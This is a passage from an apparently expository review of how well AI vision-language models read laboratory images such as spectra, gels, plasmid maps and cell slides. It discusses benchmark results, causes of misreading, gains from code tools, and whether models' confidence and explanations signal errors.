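| X-ray diffraction | Find the highest peak | 74% | Rank the peaks by height | 28% |
| Molecules | Match a drawing to its written code | 80% | Name how two variants of a molecule differ | 24% |
| Crystals | Count the kinds of atom | 85% | Identify the symmetry group | 45% |
| Laboratory photographs | Recognise equipment | 77% | Compare the hazards of two setups | 46% |

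According to *MaCBench Results*, the data table behind these averages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the highest diffraction peak every time but ranked the peaks correctly only 48 percent of the time. No model scored above 39 percent on spectra that reveal a molecule's structure, though the benchmark has only about 20 such questions, 1.7 percent of the total.

Alampara and colleagues conclude that models have a basic weakness in chaining logical steps. The ranking results fit that view, but errors in reading peak heights are a simpler explanation that also fits. Ranking several peaks requires reading several heights, and one misreading can make the order wrong even if the logic is perfect.

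*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that separates errors carried over from earlier steps from errors made within a step. It uses competition chemistry problems made up of linked parts, with partial credit for each part. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.2 percent when it solved each problem in one pass, and 30.4 percent when it took the parts one at a time and received the correct result of the previous part. Correct intermediate results therefore recovered only about seven percentage points, and most of the lost marks came from errors within individual parts. This is a reason to doubt that long chains of steps alone explain low scores, although the problems did not involve reading raw traces.

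MaCBench also tested models on the same information presented as text instead of an image, and they did better with text on every task compared. For the positions of diffraction peaks, performance rose by nearly 35 percent. If this figure refers to the same questions as the table above, where the average with images was 74 percent, the increase must be relative and would bring the models close to a perfect score.

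Other changes had less consistent effects. Removing technical terms helped on some tasks, including reading diffraction patterns. Step-by-step instructions helped most models with spectra but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the four. Replacing "image" with "diagram" or "plot" could change Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on some questions.

In their preprint, Alampara and colleagues tested whether models do better on well-known crystals by counting Google results for each structure. The structures that models got right had more results, even when the question was only how many kinds of atom the picture showed. The researchers suspect that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. However, well-known crystals such as table salt also tend to be simple, which would produce the same correlation in a model that relied on the picture. The concern still matters in a laboratory,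 because the interesting traces often differ from textbook examples.

GPT-5.2 scored 72.6 percent on Inspect Evals' version of *MaCBench* in April 2026, and the original researchers' code gave the same figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader in the first study, scored 69.0 percent. A gain of less than four points is surprisingly small for models released about a year and a half apart. Inspect Evals didn't prompt GPT-5.2 to reason step by step, which may have lowered its score. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 68.8 percent, about the same as the best model in 2024.

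Neither model is among the leaders of autumn 2026, so 72.6 percent is probably below what the best models can do. LamaLab and M3RG, the groups that built *MaCBench*, run a leaderboard that plots each model by release date and flags any release that scored lower than its predecessor in the same family. A laboratory that depends on a model to read one kind of plot would benefit from keeping a few test images of its own and re-running them after every upgrade.

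### Spectra from published papers

*SpecVQA* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of spectra, with 620 figures from the scientific literature covering seven types of measurement. These include absorption of visible and ultraviolet light, mass spectrometry (which sorts molecules and their fragments by mass) and nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR (which shows how a molecule's atoms are connected). Each figure has five questions. Of the 3,100 questions, 2,080 ask for a description, such as the position of a peak, and 1,020 require reasoning, such as a calculation or a comparison.

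| Model | Description | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.8% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 70.2% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | 67.8% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.5% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 46.6% | 31.8% | 37.5% |

The middle columns cover questions in English, while the overall score also includes a Chinese version. The strongest models do about as well on reasoning as on description, but DeepSeek-VL2 scores 15 points lower on reasoning.

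The ranking may be biased because OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and answers. Experts then checked and revised them, but o4-mini also marked the replies. Gemini models took the first four places, and o4-mini tied with the much larger GPT-5. Gemini models may be better at reading plots, but models may also do better on questions drafted by a model from their own family.

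The marking is also far more generous than in VIALS, since a number counts as correct if it is within about 5 percent. For some measurements, this hides errors that matter to a biologist. DNA absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly at 260 nanometres. Phenol, a chemical used to purify DNA, peaks near 270, so a peak at 270 suggests that some phenol remains in the sample. A model that reads 260 as 270 is off by only 3.8 percent and gets full marks, but a student who relied on that reading could end up purifying a clean sample again.

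Shen and colleagues also asked models to turn the picture back into data by writing out the points of the curve. They scored the result with

Score = 1 − d / D²

where D is the greatest distance between any two points and d the average squared distance from points on one curve to the nearest points on the other, added up in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the general models, with 0.895.

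A model can score high on this measure and still miss a peak, because most of a spectrum is flat baseline, which is easy to reproduce. For example, if a model reproduces a curve of 1,000 points but leaves out a narrow peak that takes up 20 of them and is half as tall as D, d is at most 0.02 × 0.25 × D², and the score is still about 0.995. A second measure, based on the single worst point, detects such omissions better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.799 on it.

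The task is difficult partly because a spectrum can have thousands of points to list. Some models cut the list short or replaced the rest with an ellipsis. Shen and colleagues trained a small model to list only the points where the curve bends and a sparse sample of the baseline, then used software to fill in the gaps. This approach scored 0.978 on the average measure and 0.960 on the worst-point measure, compared with about 0.41 and 0.38 for the same model trained on full-length lists.

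Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SpecX*, using spectra for 1.7 million molecules. Specialised models handled the signal better, while general models reasoned well at a high level but couldn't tie that reasoning precisely to the spectrum.

Models also struggle with interpretation in practical settings. *LabOPBench* (2026) has 756 questions about laboratory decisions, and the top model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8 percent. Eight models averaged 41.7 percent on the questions about characterisation, which means establishing what a sample is. One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the open answers and were also among the models tested, although neither came first.

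### Test strips

A lateral-flow strip, the format of most home pregnancy tests, draws liquid past a test line and a control line. If the control line doesn't appear, the test is invalid regardless of the test line. On many strips even a faint test line counts as positive, and a line that faint can disappear when the photograph is shrunk. A line that appears long after the recommended reading time may be only a trace of dried liquid, and the photograph doesn't show how long the student waited.

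VIALS scores strips only as part of a mixed group of seven tasks, which also includes charts of inheritance in families. Seven of the ten models scored 14.3 percent on that group, or three correct answers out of 21, but this gives almost no information about how well they read strips.

### The picture or the data file

A strip has to be photographed unless the laboratory owns an electronic reader. Most other instruments save their measurements in a file and draw the plot from it, so the user can give the model either one. The plot always contains less information than the file, and sometimes it lacks the detail the question is about.

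In an NMR spectrum, neighbouring atoms split a peak into several smaller ones, and the spacing between these shows how the atoms are connected. A typical spacing is 7 hertz, while the whole spectrum on a common type of instrument is about 4,000 hertz wide. In a picture 1,000 pixels across, each pixel therefore covers 4 hertz, and the two halves of a split peak lie less than two pixels apart. Neither a person nor a model could measure that spacing reliably from the picture. A data file of the same spectrum with 32,000 points has one point for every eighth of a hertz.

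Amplification curves have the same problem in a milder form. Quantitative PCR copies DNA in repeated cycles and measures a fluorescent signal after each one. The earlier the curve crosses a threshold, the more DNA was in the sample. Because the DNA roughly doubles each cycle, an error of c cycles changes the estimate by a factor of about 2^c. If a plot shows 40 cycles across 800 pixels, misreading the crossing point by 10 pixels is an error of half a cycle, which changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.41. The instrument's results table typically gives the crossing point to a hundredth of a cycle, a difference of less than 1 percent in the estimate.

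The likely mistake with chromatograms is to compare the heights of peaks instead of their areas. A chromatograph separates a mixture and plots the detector's signal as each substance comes out. The amount of a substance depends on the area under its peak. If two peaks are equally tall but one is twice as wide, the wider one represents about twice as much substance, provided the detector responds equally to both. A model that compares heights will call the two amounts equal. The instrument's software has usually calculated the areas already.

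Thousands of dots can overlap in a flow cytometry plot, so nobody can recount them from the image. A model also can't use the image to redraw an earlier gate or check a signal that isn't on either axis. For that it would need the data file, which holds every signal for every cell.

A flow cytometry data file may be too large to paste into a conversation, since a sample of 50,000 cells with 12 signals each contains 600,000 numbers. The user can instead send the model the table of gates and percentages from the cytometer's software, or let a model with access to code process the file.

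*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an NMR file may need little preparation. The researchers simulated spectra with a web tool, downloaded the data, and used a short script to extract the peaks, sort them and write them into the question as text. For one type of spectrum, in which every signal appears twice, the script also removed the duplicates before sorting.

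Spectra are hard to interpret even when a model receives the exact peak positions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NMRTrans*, trained a specialised model on lists of peaks from real experiments. The correct molecule was among its ten best guesses 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the strongest earlier method. Sometimes a single measurement is not enough. *SpectraLLM* (2025) describes molecules that its model identified correctly only after receiving a second type of spectrum.

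A picture is the wrong input when the answer depends on an exact value, a small difference, overlapping peaks or dots, or a signal that isn't plotted. It is reasonable for judging the overall shape of a trace, and can show features that are missing from a summary table. For example, the software may assign a crossing point to an amplification curve that drifts slowly upwards without the usual S shape, and in the table that sample looks like any other positive result. If a student sends both the table and the plot, the model may be able to detect the odd curve from the plot and can take the numbers from the table.

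## Why do models misread images, and how much do software tools recover?

Software tools recover much of the lost accuracy. Claude Opus 5's score on VIALS rose from 24.4 to 65.8 percent when Lau and colleagues let it use code. The code ran without internet access, so it couldn't supply any biology the model didn't already know. Missing knowledge can therefore explain fewer than half of this model's failures without code.

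### Candidate causes

A service may shrink an image before passing it to the model, removing detail the model needs. Cropping the original image to the relevant area might restore that detail.

A model can also miscount or mislocate things even when it receives the detail. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done this when it counted five outlined cells instead of six, as described earlier.

A model may also misread an image because it doesn't know the conventions of the display. One VIALS task shows an evolutionary tree and asks for the smallest named group that contains both *Salmonella* and another bacterium. The branching shows how organisms are related, regardless of how close their names are on the page. GPT-5.6 Sol answered Enterobacteriaceae instead of the larger group Enterobacterales, and Lau and colleagues attribute the error to how close the names are on the page. But biologists placed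 both bacteria in the Enterobacteriaceae until 2016, so the model may have recalled an old classification without reading the tree.

That would be a case of a model answering from what is typical instead of what the image shows. A plasmid map in VIALS gives a clearer example. GLM-4.6V had to identify which features on the map, drawn as coloured rectangles, were at least 600 base pairs long. It chose the "gypsy insulators", and its stated reason was that they are typically that long. Measuring the rectangles shows that the correct features are instead ampR, the pUC origin and *white*.

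The measurement itself is simple. On a map drawn as a straight line, a feature has the length

L = N × w / W

where N is the length of the whole plasmid, w the width of the feature's rectangle and W the width of the map. Suppose a plasmid of 9,000 base pairs fills 1,800 pixels. A rectangle 100 pixels wide then stands for 500 base pairs, however long such features usually are.

### How often each kind of error occurs

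Lau and colleagues tried to count how often each cause of error occurred. For every task a model got wrong at least once, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined the first wrong attempt and chose one main cause from a list of seven.

| Main cause of the error | Range across ten models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quantification error | 28.2–41.8% | 41.8% |
| Wrong value or feature selected | 12.9–26.3% | 14.2% |
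| Overlooked evidence | 12.0–20.7% | 15.6% |
| Misread convention of the display | 14.0–21.8% | 14.2% |
| Quantitative reasoning error | 3.8–10.7% | 6.4% |
| Misapplied scientific principle | 2.3–6.4% | 3.5% |
| Fabricated finding | 0–4.3% | 4.3% |

The top four rows are all errors in reading the image, and together they make up 83 to 93 percent of each model's errors. Lau and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with getting information out of an image than with calculating or applying science afterwards.

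Wrong counts are the most common error for every model, and they include miscounts of atoms in a molecule and contacts between a drug and a protein, as well as colonies and cells. GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages are consistent with 141 tasks with errors, 59 of them wrong counts. VIALS has only 23 tasks on counting and quantification, so at least 36 of the wrong counts came from other kinds of image.

This table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was given the question, the reference answer, the wrong answer and the model's written reasoning, but not the image. Those inputs can show that a model counted five cells instead of six, but not whether the sixth cell was faint, merged with a neighbour or in plain view. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lau and colleagues do not report that human experts checked the labels.

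The classifier's instructions also biased it towards explanations based on missing knowledge. It had to avoid labels such as "raw perception", and the instructions defined each of the four reading categories as a case of not knowing something. The paper's "visual quantification error" category, for instance, was defined as a failure to know the scientific rule for what to count. GPT-5.6 Sol's count of five cells out of six doesn't fit that definition, since the model applied the rule correctly. Because there was no category for failing to see something, the table can't show how many errors come from perception and how many from missing knowledge.

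The figure for fabricated findings could easily be too low. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed three real hydrogen bonds in a protein and three that don't exist. A classifier can catch this without the image because the reference answer names the real bonds. But when the reference answer is only a number, such as a count of bands, the classifier can't tell an invented band from a miscount.

### What tools add

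The tool experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the conditions and measures the result. Each model worked on an isolated Linux computer that held the image file. It could write and run Python code with standard image-processing packages, view the crops it made, and keep working until it was ready to answer. For the plasmid map, a program could find the edges of each rectangle by colour and apply the formula above.

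A harness is a program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. Lau and colleagues ran seven models in the OpenCode harness. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in their makers' own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code.

| Model | Harness | Direct reading | With tools | Tokens used | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | × 139 | $0.065 → $0.917 |
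| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | × 182 | $0.065 → $1.047 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | × 28 | $0.239 → $0.676 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | × 432 | $0.007 → $0.374 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | × 40 | $0.037 → $0.271 |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | × 37 | $0.049 → $0.337 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | × 11 | $0.037 → $0.155 |
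| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | × 285 | $0.024 → $0.716 |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | × 10 | $0.003 → $0.011 |

The differences among the top three models are within the uncertainty of a 161-task test, but most of the gains from tools are far larger than that uncertainty. The gains are also much larger than those on published figures, where tools reportedly added about 7 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score on FigQA.

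A model's score without tools barely predicts its score with them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash both score 26.5 percent without tools, but their scores with tools are at least 11 points apart. The harness can also affect the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 9 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, but it used more than three times as many tokens in Codex, so it isn't clear whether Codex is the better program or just lets the model work for longer. The choice of harness made hardly any difference for Claude Opus 5.

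GLM-4.6V, one of the weakest models at direct reading, got worse with tools. A model using tools has to write working code, interpret the output and save its answer to the right file. For a weak model, these steps may introduce more errors than the tools correct.

Costs rose much less than token counts. Claude Opus 5 used 139 times as many tokens in OpenCode but cost only 14 times as much, probably because a harness resends the earlier conversation at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed. Lau and colleagues consider the expense a serious drawback because scientists can read these images without tools. I agree for a company with a million images to process, but 92 cents for a single gel is little compared with several minutes of a scientist's time. The larger problem is that a third of the answers are still wrong, so someone has to check them.

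### A perception gap and an interpretation gap

Lau and colleagues infer two separate weaknesses from these results. They call the errors that tools correct a "perception gap", meaning that the models have much of the necessary knowledge but can't apply it through direct vision. They call the remaining errors an "interpretation gap", which they say consists mainly of mistakes in reading scientific displays and applying other specialist knowledge.

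The improvement from cropping and measuring is good evidence for a perception gap, because these tools would not have helped this much if models had failed by not knowing which objects to count, as the error classifier's instructions assumed. But "perception" covers at least two of the candidate causes: weakness in the model's own vision, and detail lost when a service shrinks the image. If a crop helps by restoring lost detail, the model's vision wasn't at fault. Code can also replace vision altogether, for example by counting patches of colour. Lau and colleagues don't report how much each of these effects contributed to the improvement.

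The evidence for the interpretation gap is weaker because the published error table covers only direct reading. Some of the remaining failures could be incorrect measurements by the models' own code, nearly correct answers that failed the strict marking, or details that were still hard to see after enlargement.

Lau and colleagues also don't break down the tool-assisted scores by type of image. The software-generated diagrams have clean lines and solid colours, which are easy for code to measure. Tools could help less on a photograph of a plate with glare and uneven light.

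More computation, rather than the tools themselves, could explain the whole gain. A model that uses 139 times as many tokens has far more chances to reconsider, and the experiment had no condition in which models got the extra reasoning without the tools. There is some evidence against this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 285 times as many tokens and gained 13.7 points, while Kimi K3 used 28 times as many and gained 43.3. Extra attempts alone also don't match the accuracy reached with tools, since the best Pass@3 by direct reading was only about 40 percent.

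### Extra reasoning without tools

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested extra reasoning and tools separately. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 questions covering 17 kinds of task, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of ropes, counting copies of a shape, or following a curve and listing the labels along it. Software laid out each scene so that the correct answer was certain, and an image generator turned the layout into a realistic picture. The questions require no specialist knowledge. Three people averaged 96.1 percent and took about 34 seconds per question.

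| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, image withheld | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with the image, reasoning off | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with the image, highest reasoning effort | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools in Codex, same effort | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, highest reasoning effort | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 with tools in Claude Code | 50.6% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 did no better with the image than without it. Raising the reasoning effort to the maximum added 8 points but made each question cost nearly a hundred times as much. Tools then added another 27 points, so most of the gain on these tasks came from tools rather than extra reasoning. This may be less true of VIALS, because Zhang, Tao and colleagues chose tasks that can't be solved with a single look at the image, while some VIALS questions involve calculations that more reasoning might well improve.

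Two of the error patterns matter for laboratory images. Models undercounted objects, and the share they missed grew with the true number, so they would report too few objects on a crowded plate. When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting missed every real difference. Zhang, Tao and colleagues suggest that models default to "same" as the safe answer when they can't make out a fine difference. A model that does this would tend to call two similar bands equal.

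ActiveVision also shows how tools fail. In one task, the model had to count the enclosed areas in a network of strands laid over cobblestones. Its code treated the stones' texture as part of the network and returned 12 areas instead of 10, and the model accepted the result. In another, the code classified a shadowed hedge as an open path through a maze. A person who glanced at the marked-up image would have spotted the mistake, but a model with poor vision will struggle to check its own code. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the model a program built for the job, such as GelGenie for finding gel bands, instead of having it write its own.

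Tools were slow and expensive here too. Each question took 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

### What goes wrong in counting

Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the problem. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to count characters in text and black stones in pictures of a Go board. The text examples went up to 99 characters, but the pictures only went up to 49 stones. The model counted text perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on the boards fell to almost zero above 49 stones. It had learned the numbers from 50 to 99 in text but couldn't apply them to pictures.

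A model that gives the wrong count may still have the right one in its internal activity. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct count from that activity, and found signs that the model had extracted the count at an early stage and lost it before answering. The paper also warns that probes trained to detect errors may succeed just by recognising crowded images, on which models make more mistakes.

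Newer models count better, at least in everyday photographs. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting, compared with 94.0 for people, and it beat a specialist program at finding objects in ordinary images. Current models still fail on harder questions. For 61.8 percent of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual perception, no model answered correctly in an early round of testing.

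Models still lag on specialist images despite better counting. In a microscopy and pathology task, which involved outlining the nuclei in images of skin-tumour tissue and naming each one's type, Astra scored 23.8, a specialist program 57.1 and people 82.0. Rasheed and colleagues report that, in the examples they examined, models could find and outline nuclei accurately but often gave them the wrong type. These errors seem to come from interpretation, so better perception alone won't fix them. However, the score is an average that weighs rare types as much as common ones, so a model that does well on the common types can still score badly.

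### Expectation in place of evidence

The plasmid map is only one example, but a controlled experiment has produced the same kind of error hundreds of times. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows something familiar, such as a rabbit with two ears, and the other is the same picture with a different number of parts, such as four ears. Because the numbers are mostly small and the parts are clearly visible, a model that can count at all should do about equally well on both.

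The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the normal pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. The human answer was a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on the altered ones.

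On the altered pictures, models gave the usual number 39.1 percent of the time and some other wrong number 11.4 percent of the time, so 77 percent of the errors were the usual number. The multiple-choice format didn't cause this, because the proportions were similar when models had to write the number themselves. In 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased* reported an accuracy of about 17 percent on altered pictures of well-known subjects. Models have probably improved since then, though the two sets of pictures are different.

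Models gave the usual count instead of the correct one most often when something was missing. They did so in about two thirds of cases after the researchers removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, and in 22 to 36 percent after the researchers added one. If the same holds for laboratory images, a model would be more likely to report an expected band that is missing than to overlook an unexpected one. No study seems to have tested this on gels.

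Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the models' expectations. Replacing the subject's name in the question, for example "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the expectation must come from recognising the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Telling models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw also added 4.3 points, so adding "count carefully" to a question is unlikely to help much. The main results came from models with reasoning switched off, which may make the models look worse than they are in normal use. But when the researchers switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points.

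### Questions that need no image

A model can also score higher by giving the expected answer, because that answer is usually right. It then gets credit for reading an image it hardly used.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, measured this effect in pathology. They began by asking 17 models whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes shown on 129 slides. They tested each model with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with only the area that experts had marked as diseased. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

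The researchers then built CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 four-option questions on 9,985 tissue slides. They drew partly on older tests and found that the wording often gave the answer away. One question asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation", which is the definition of the correct option, grade 2. In another, the correct option was long and detailed, while the other three were short. In an older test called WSI-Bench, someone could score about 49 percent by always picking the longest option. The team had a language model rewrite 25,496 questions to even out the options and 12,534 to remove hints from the question itself.

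After this cleaning, the correct option was the longest in 25 percent of the questions, as expected by chance. Yet Qwen3-32B, a language model that received only the text, still answered 41 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent on WSI-Bench. Much of its remaining advantage over chance probably comes from knowing which answers are common. If most tumours of one kind are grade 2, for example, "grade 2" is a good guess for any slide. Pathologists who reviewed a sample of questions from older tests judged that only about 10 percent could be answered from the text alone. They were presumably judging whether the text was enough to determine the answer, but a model can score well above chance by guessing the most likely one.

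Zhang, Zhou and colleagues kept these questions because pathologists use the same kind of prior knowledge. However, they compared every model's score with its score without the image. The table covers 13,717 questions that general models had tended to get wrong without the image.

| Model | With the slide | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| PairSlide | 67.4% | 57.8% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 46.6% | 43.4% |
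| SlideChat | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 27.4% | 27.9% |

For the two established slide models, WSI-LLaVA and SlideChat, the slide was worth less than 4 points. MedVLM-R1 did slightly better without it. PairSlide is the team's own model. They trained it on pairs of slides with the same question and opposite answers, so that it could improve only by using the image. Their abstract credits it with a gain of 15.29 percent from image evidence, but that figure comes from a formula:

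A × (A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is the accuracy with the slide and B the accuracy without it. The plain difference is 9.6 points.

All of these are open models that read pathology slides, so the numbers don't transfer to Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol reading a gel. The problem is also less severe on some tests. Without images, models score close to chance on the multiple-choice part of MMBU, and MicroVQA's questions were rewritten to remove shortcuts in the wording.

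Lau and colleagues report no blind baseline for VIALS, meaning scores for models that answer the questions without the images. A model can't guess the number of colonies on a plate from the question alone, but it might guess which bonds hold a well-known drug in place, or which features of a plasmid are usually longer than 600 base pairs. Some of the 26.5 percent that the best models achieved by direct reading may therefore depend little on the images. Running the 161 questions again without the images would show how much. A biologist can do the same with her own question. If the model gives the same confident answer without the photograph, it probably made little use of the photograph the first time.

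## Do models signal when a reading is wrong?

Models give only weak signs that a reading is wrong. Those that state their confidence tend to be right somewhat more often when they are confident, but at least 70 percent of confident answers on VIALS were still wrong. Written explanations and repeated runs give further hints, though a model can explain a wrong reading fluently and repeat it every time.

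### Four kinds of error

Suppose the student hoped to see a 750-base-pair band in lane 4 of her gel, but the lane is empty. The model's reply could be wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | "Lane 4 has a band at 750" (the band is in lane 5) | A second look at the photograph |
| Fabricated detail | "There is a faint smear near the bottom" (there isn't) | A second look at the photograph |
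| Unjustified diagnosis | "Your enzyme has lost its activity" | Another experiment |
| Unjustified certainty | "Lane 4 is definitely empty" (the photograph is blurred) | A record of how often such replies are right |

An inactive enzyme would explain the empty lane, but so would a colony without the gene or a sample with too little DNA. Unjustified certainty is the hardest error to catch in a single reply, because the reply may happen to be right.

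Most tests detect only the first kind. VIALS scores only the final answer, so a model that correctly counts six cells but also invents a dead one gets full marks. This is another reason to doubt that fabricated findings are as rare as the error classifier's results suggested.

### Stated confidence

Lau and colleagues also ran VIALS with a request for a confidence rating after each answer. On their five-point scale, 1 meant "essentially guessing", 4 meant "likely correct" and 5 meant a clear interpretation with little uncertainty. They counted answers rated 4 or 5 as confident and compared their accuracy with that of answers rated lower.

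Seven of the nine models shown gave enough low confidence ratings for a comparison. Their confident answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their other answers, so the ratings are somewhat informative. But no model was right on more than 30 percent of its confident answers. The other two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, marked more than 96 percent of their answers as confident, so their ratings are useless for filtering out wrong answers.

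Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is confident in 60 of them, and 30 percent of those are right. Of the other 40, 15 percent are right. A biologist who ignores the 40 avoids 34 errors and loses 6 correct readings, which is a good trade, but 42 of the 60 answers she keeps are still wrong.

Overconfidence also appears outside VIALS. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on radiology questions, and all eight were overconfident. Larger models were usually more accurate, but they were no better calibrated, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

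Recalibration worked much better. The researchers took questions with known answers, fitted a curve that converts a model's confidence into its actual accuracy, and applied the curve to other questions. In the mid-sized models, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open-answer questions from about 42 points to 4. But recalibration can't improve how a model ranks its answers by confidence, so a model that is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one will remain so.

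A laboratory that tests a model on its own images, as suggested earlier for Gram stains, can roughly calibrate the model's confidence ratings by recording how often readings rated 4 or 5 are correct. If 30 percent are correct, staff can treat "likely correct" as meaning a 30 percent chance of being right.

### Three attempts at the same image

On VIALS, Lau and colleagues found that the best model was correct in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3) about 40 percent of the time. Every model was correct in all three attempts (Pass^3) less than 17 percent of the time.

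These figures look different from what chance would produce. If a model had an independent 26.5 percent chance on every attempt at every task, the results would be

Pass@3 = 1 − 0.735³ ≈ 60 percent

Pass^3 = 0.265³ ≈ 2 percent

The real models solved fewer tasks at least once than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and the best of them solved far more every time. Their successes therefore cluster on certain tasks. For example, if a model averaged 26.5 percent, solving 40 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) and 17 percent all three times (Pass^3), it would fail 60 percent every time and get mixed results on only 23 percent. After a correct first answer, its second would be correct about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent after a wrong one.

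A user can see whether the answers agree, but not whether the first one was correct. Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when the model rarely repeats the same mistake, but Lau and colleagues don't report how often it does. If the model in this example gave the same wrong answer three times on 3 percent of the tasks, its unanimous answers would be right 85 percent of the time (17 out of 20). If it did so on 45 percent of the tasks, they would be right only 27 percent of the time (17 out of 62).

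In radiology, models often seem to repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. Byun and colleagues measured confidence mainly by asking each question 20 times and checking how often the answers agreed. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 95 percent, but its accuracy was 65 percent. Agreement was still better calibrated than the confidence models stated in words.

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. In one VIALS task, models had to identify which panels in a set of tissue images show clearly defined blood vessels. The correct answer is B and I, but five of nine models answered only "I".

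Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a more reliable sign of certainty if the image changes between attempts. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives the example of an ambiguous photograph in which a model identified a "pouch" every time. When the researchers altered the image slightly, the answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", which revealed the model's uncertainty.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this idea on charts, where software can redraw the same data in another style without changing the correct answer. They asked three small open models 1,050 questions, each with eight versions of the chart. Combining the eight answers gave higher accuracy than asking eight times about one version, and agreement was a better guide to which answers were right. Agreement still didn't guarantee a correct answer. When the most common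 answer was wrong, it typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of all the wrong answers.

For a gel, the equivalent would be a second photograph with different lighting or exposure. The advantage is unproven for gels, since the experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on synthetic charts.

### Explanations of blood cells

*Illusion of competence* (Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, July 2026) used images of single cells to test whether a model's explanation reveals a bad reading. The models are much older than the paper: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-VL2 and three biomedical models.

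The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cells of a given type or labels other cells as that type. Gemini 2.0 scored highest on all four tasks.

| Task | Random guessing | Gemini 2.0, no examples | Gemini 2.0, one example of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 11 types | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Bone marrow cells, 21 types | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
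| Cells from cervical smears, 29 types | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Features of white blood cells | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Current models would probably do better, but the study's work on explanations will stay relevant longer. The team gave GPT-4o extra training on blood cells, which made it the best of the vision-language models at classifying them, and had it explain its answers. An expert then classified 110 of the cells, read the explanation for each one and rated it from 1 (excellent) to 5 (misleading). Half of GPT-4o's answers on these cells were wrong, but the expert didn't know which.

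The expert's ratings averaged 1.1 for explanations of correct answers and 2.8 for explanations of wrong answers. The expert rated 30 percent of the explanations of wrong answers as poor or misleading, which Kukuljan and colleagues rightly present as a serious failing. The other 70 percent may be more worrying, because they seemed at least fair to someone who had just examined the cell, and a student would find them even harder to fault.

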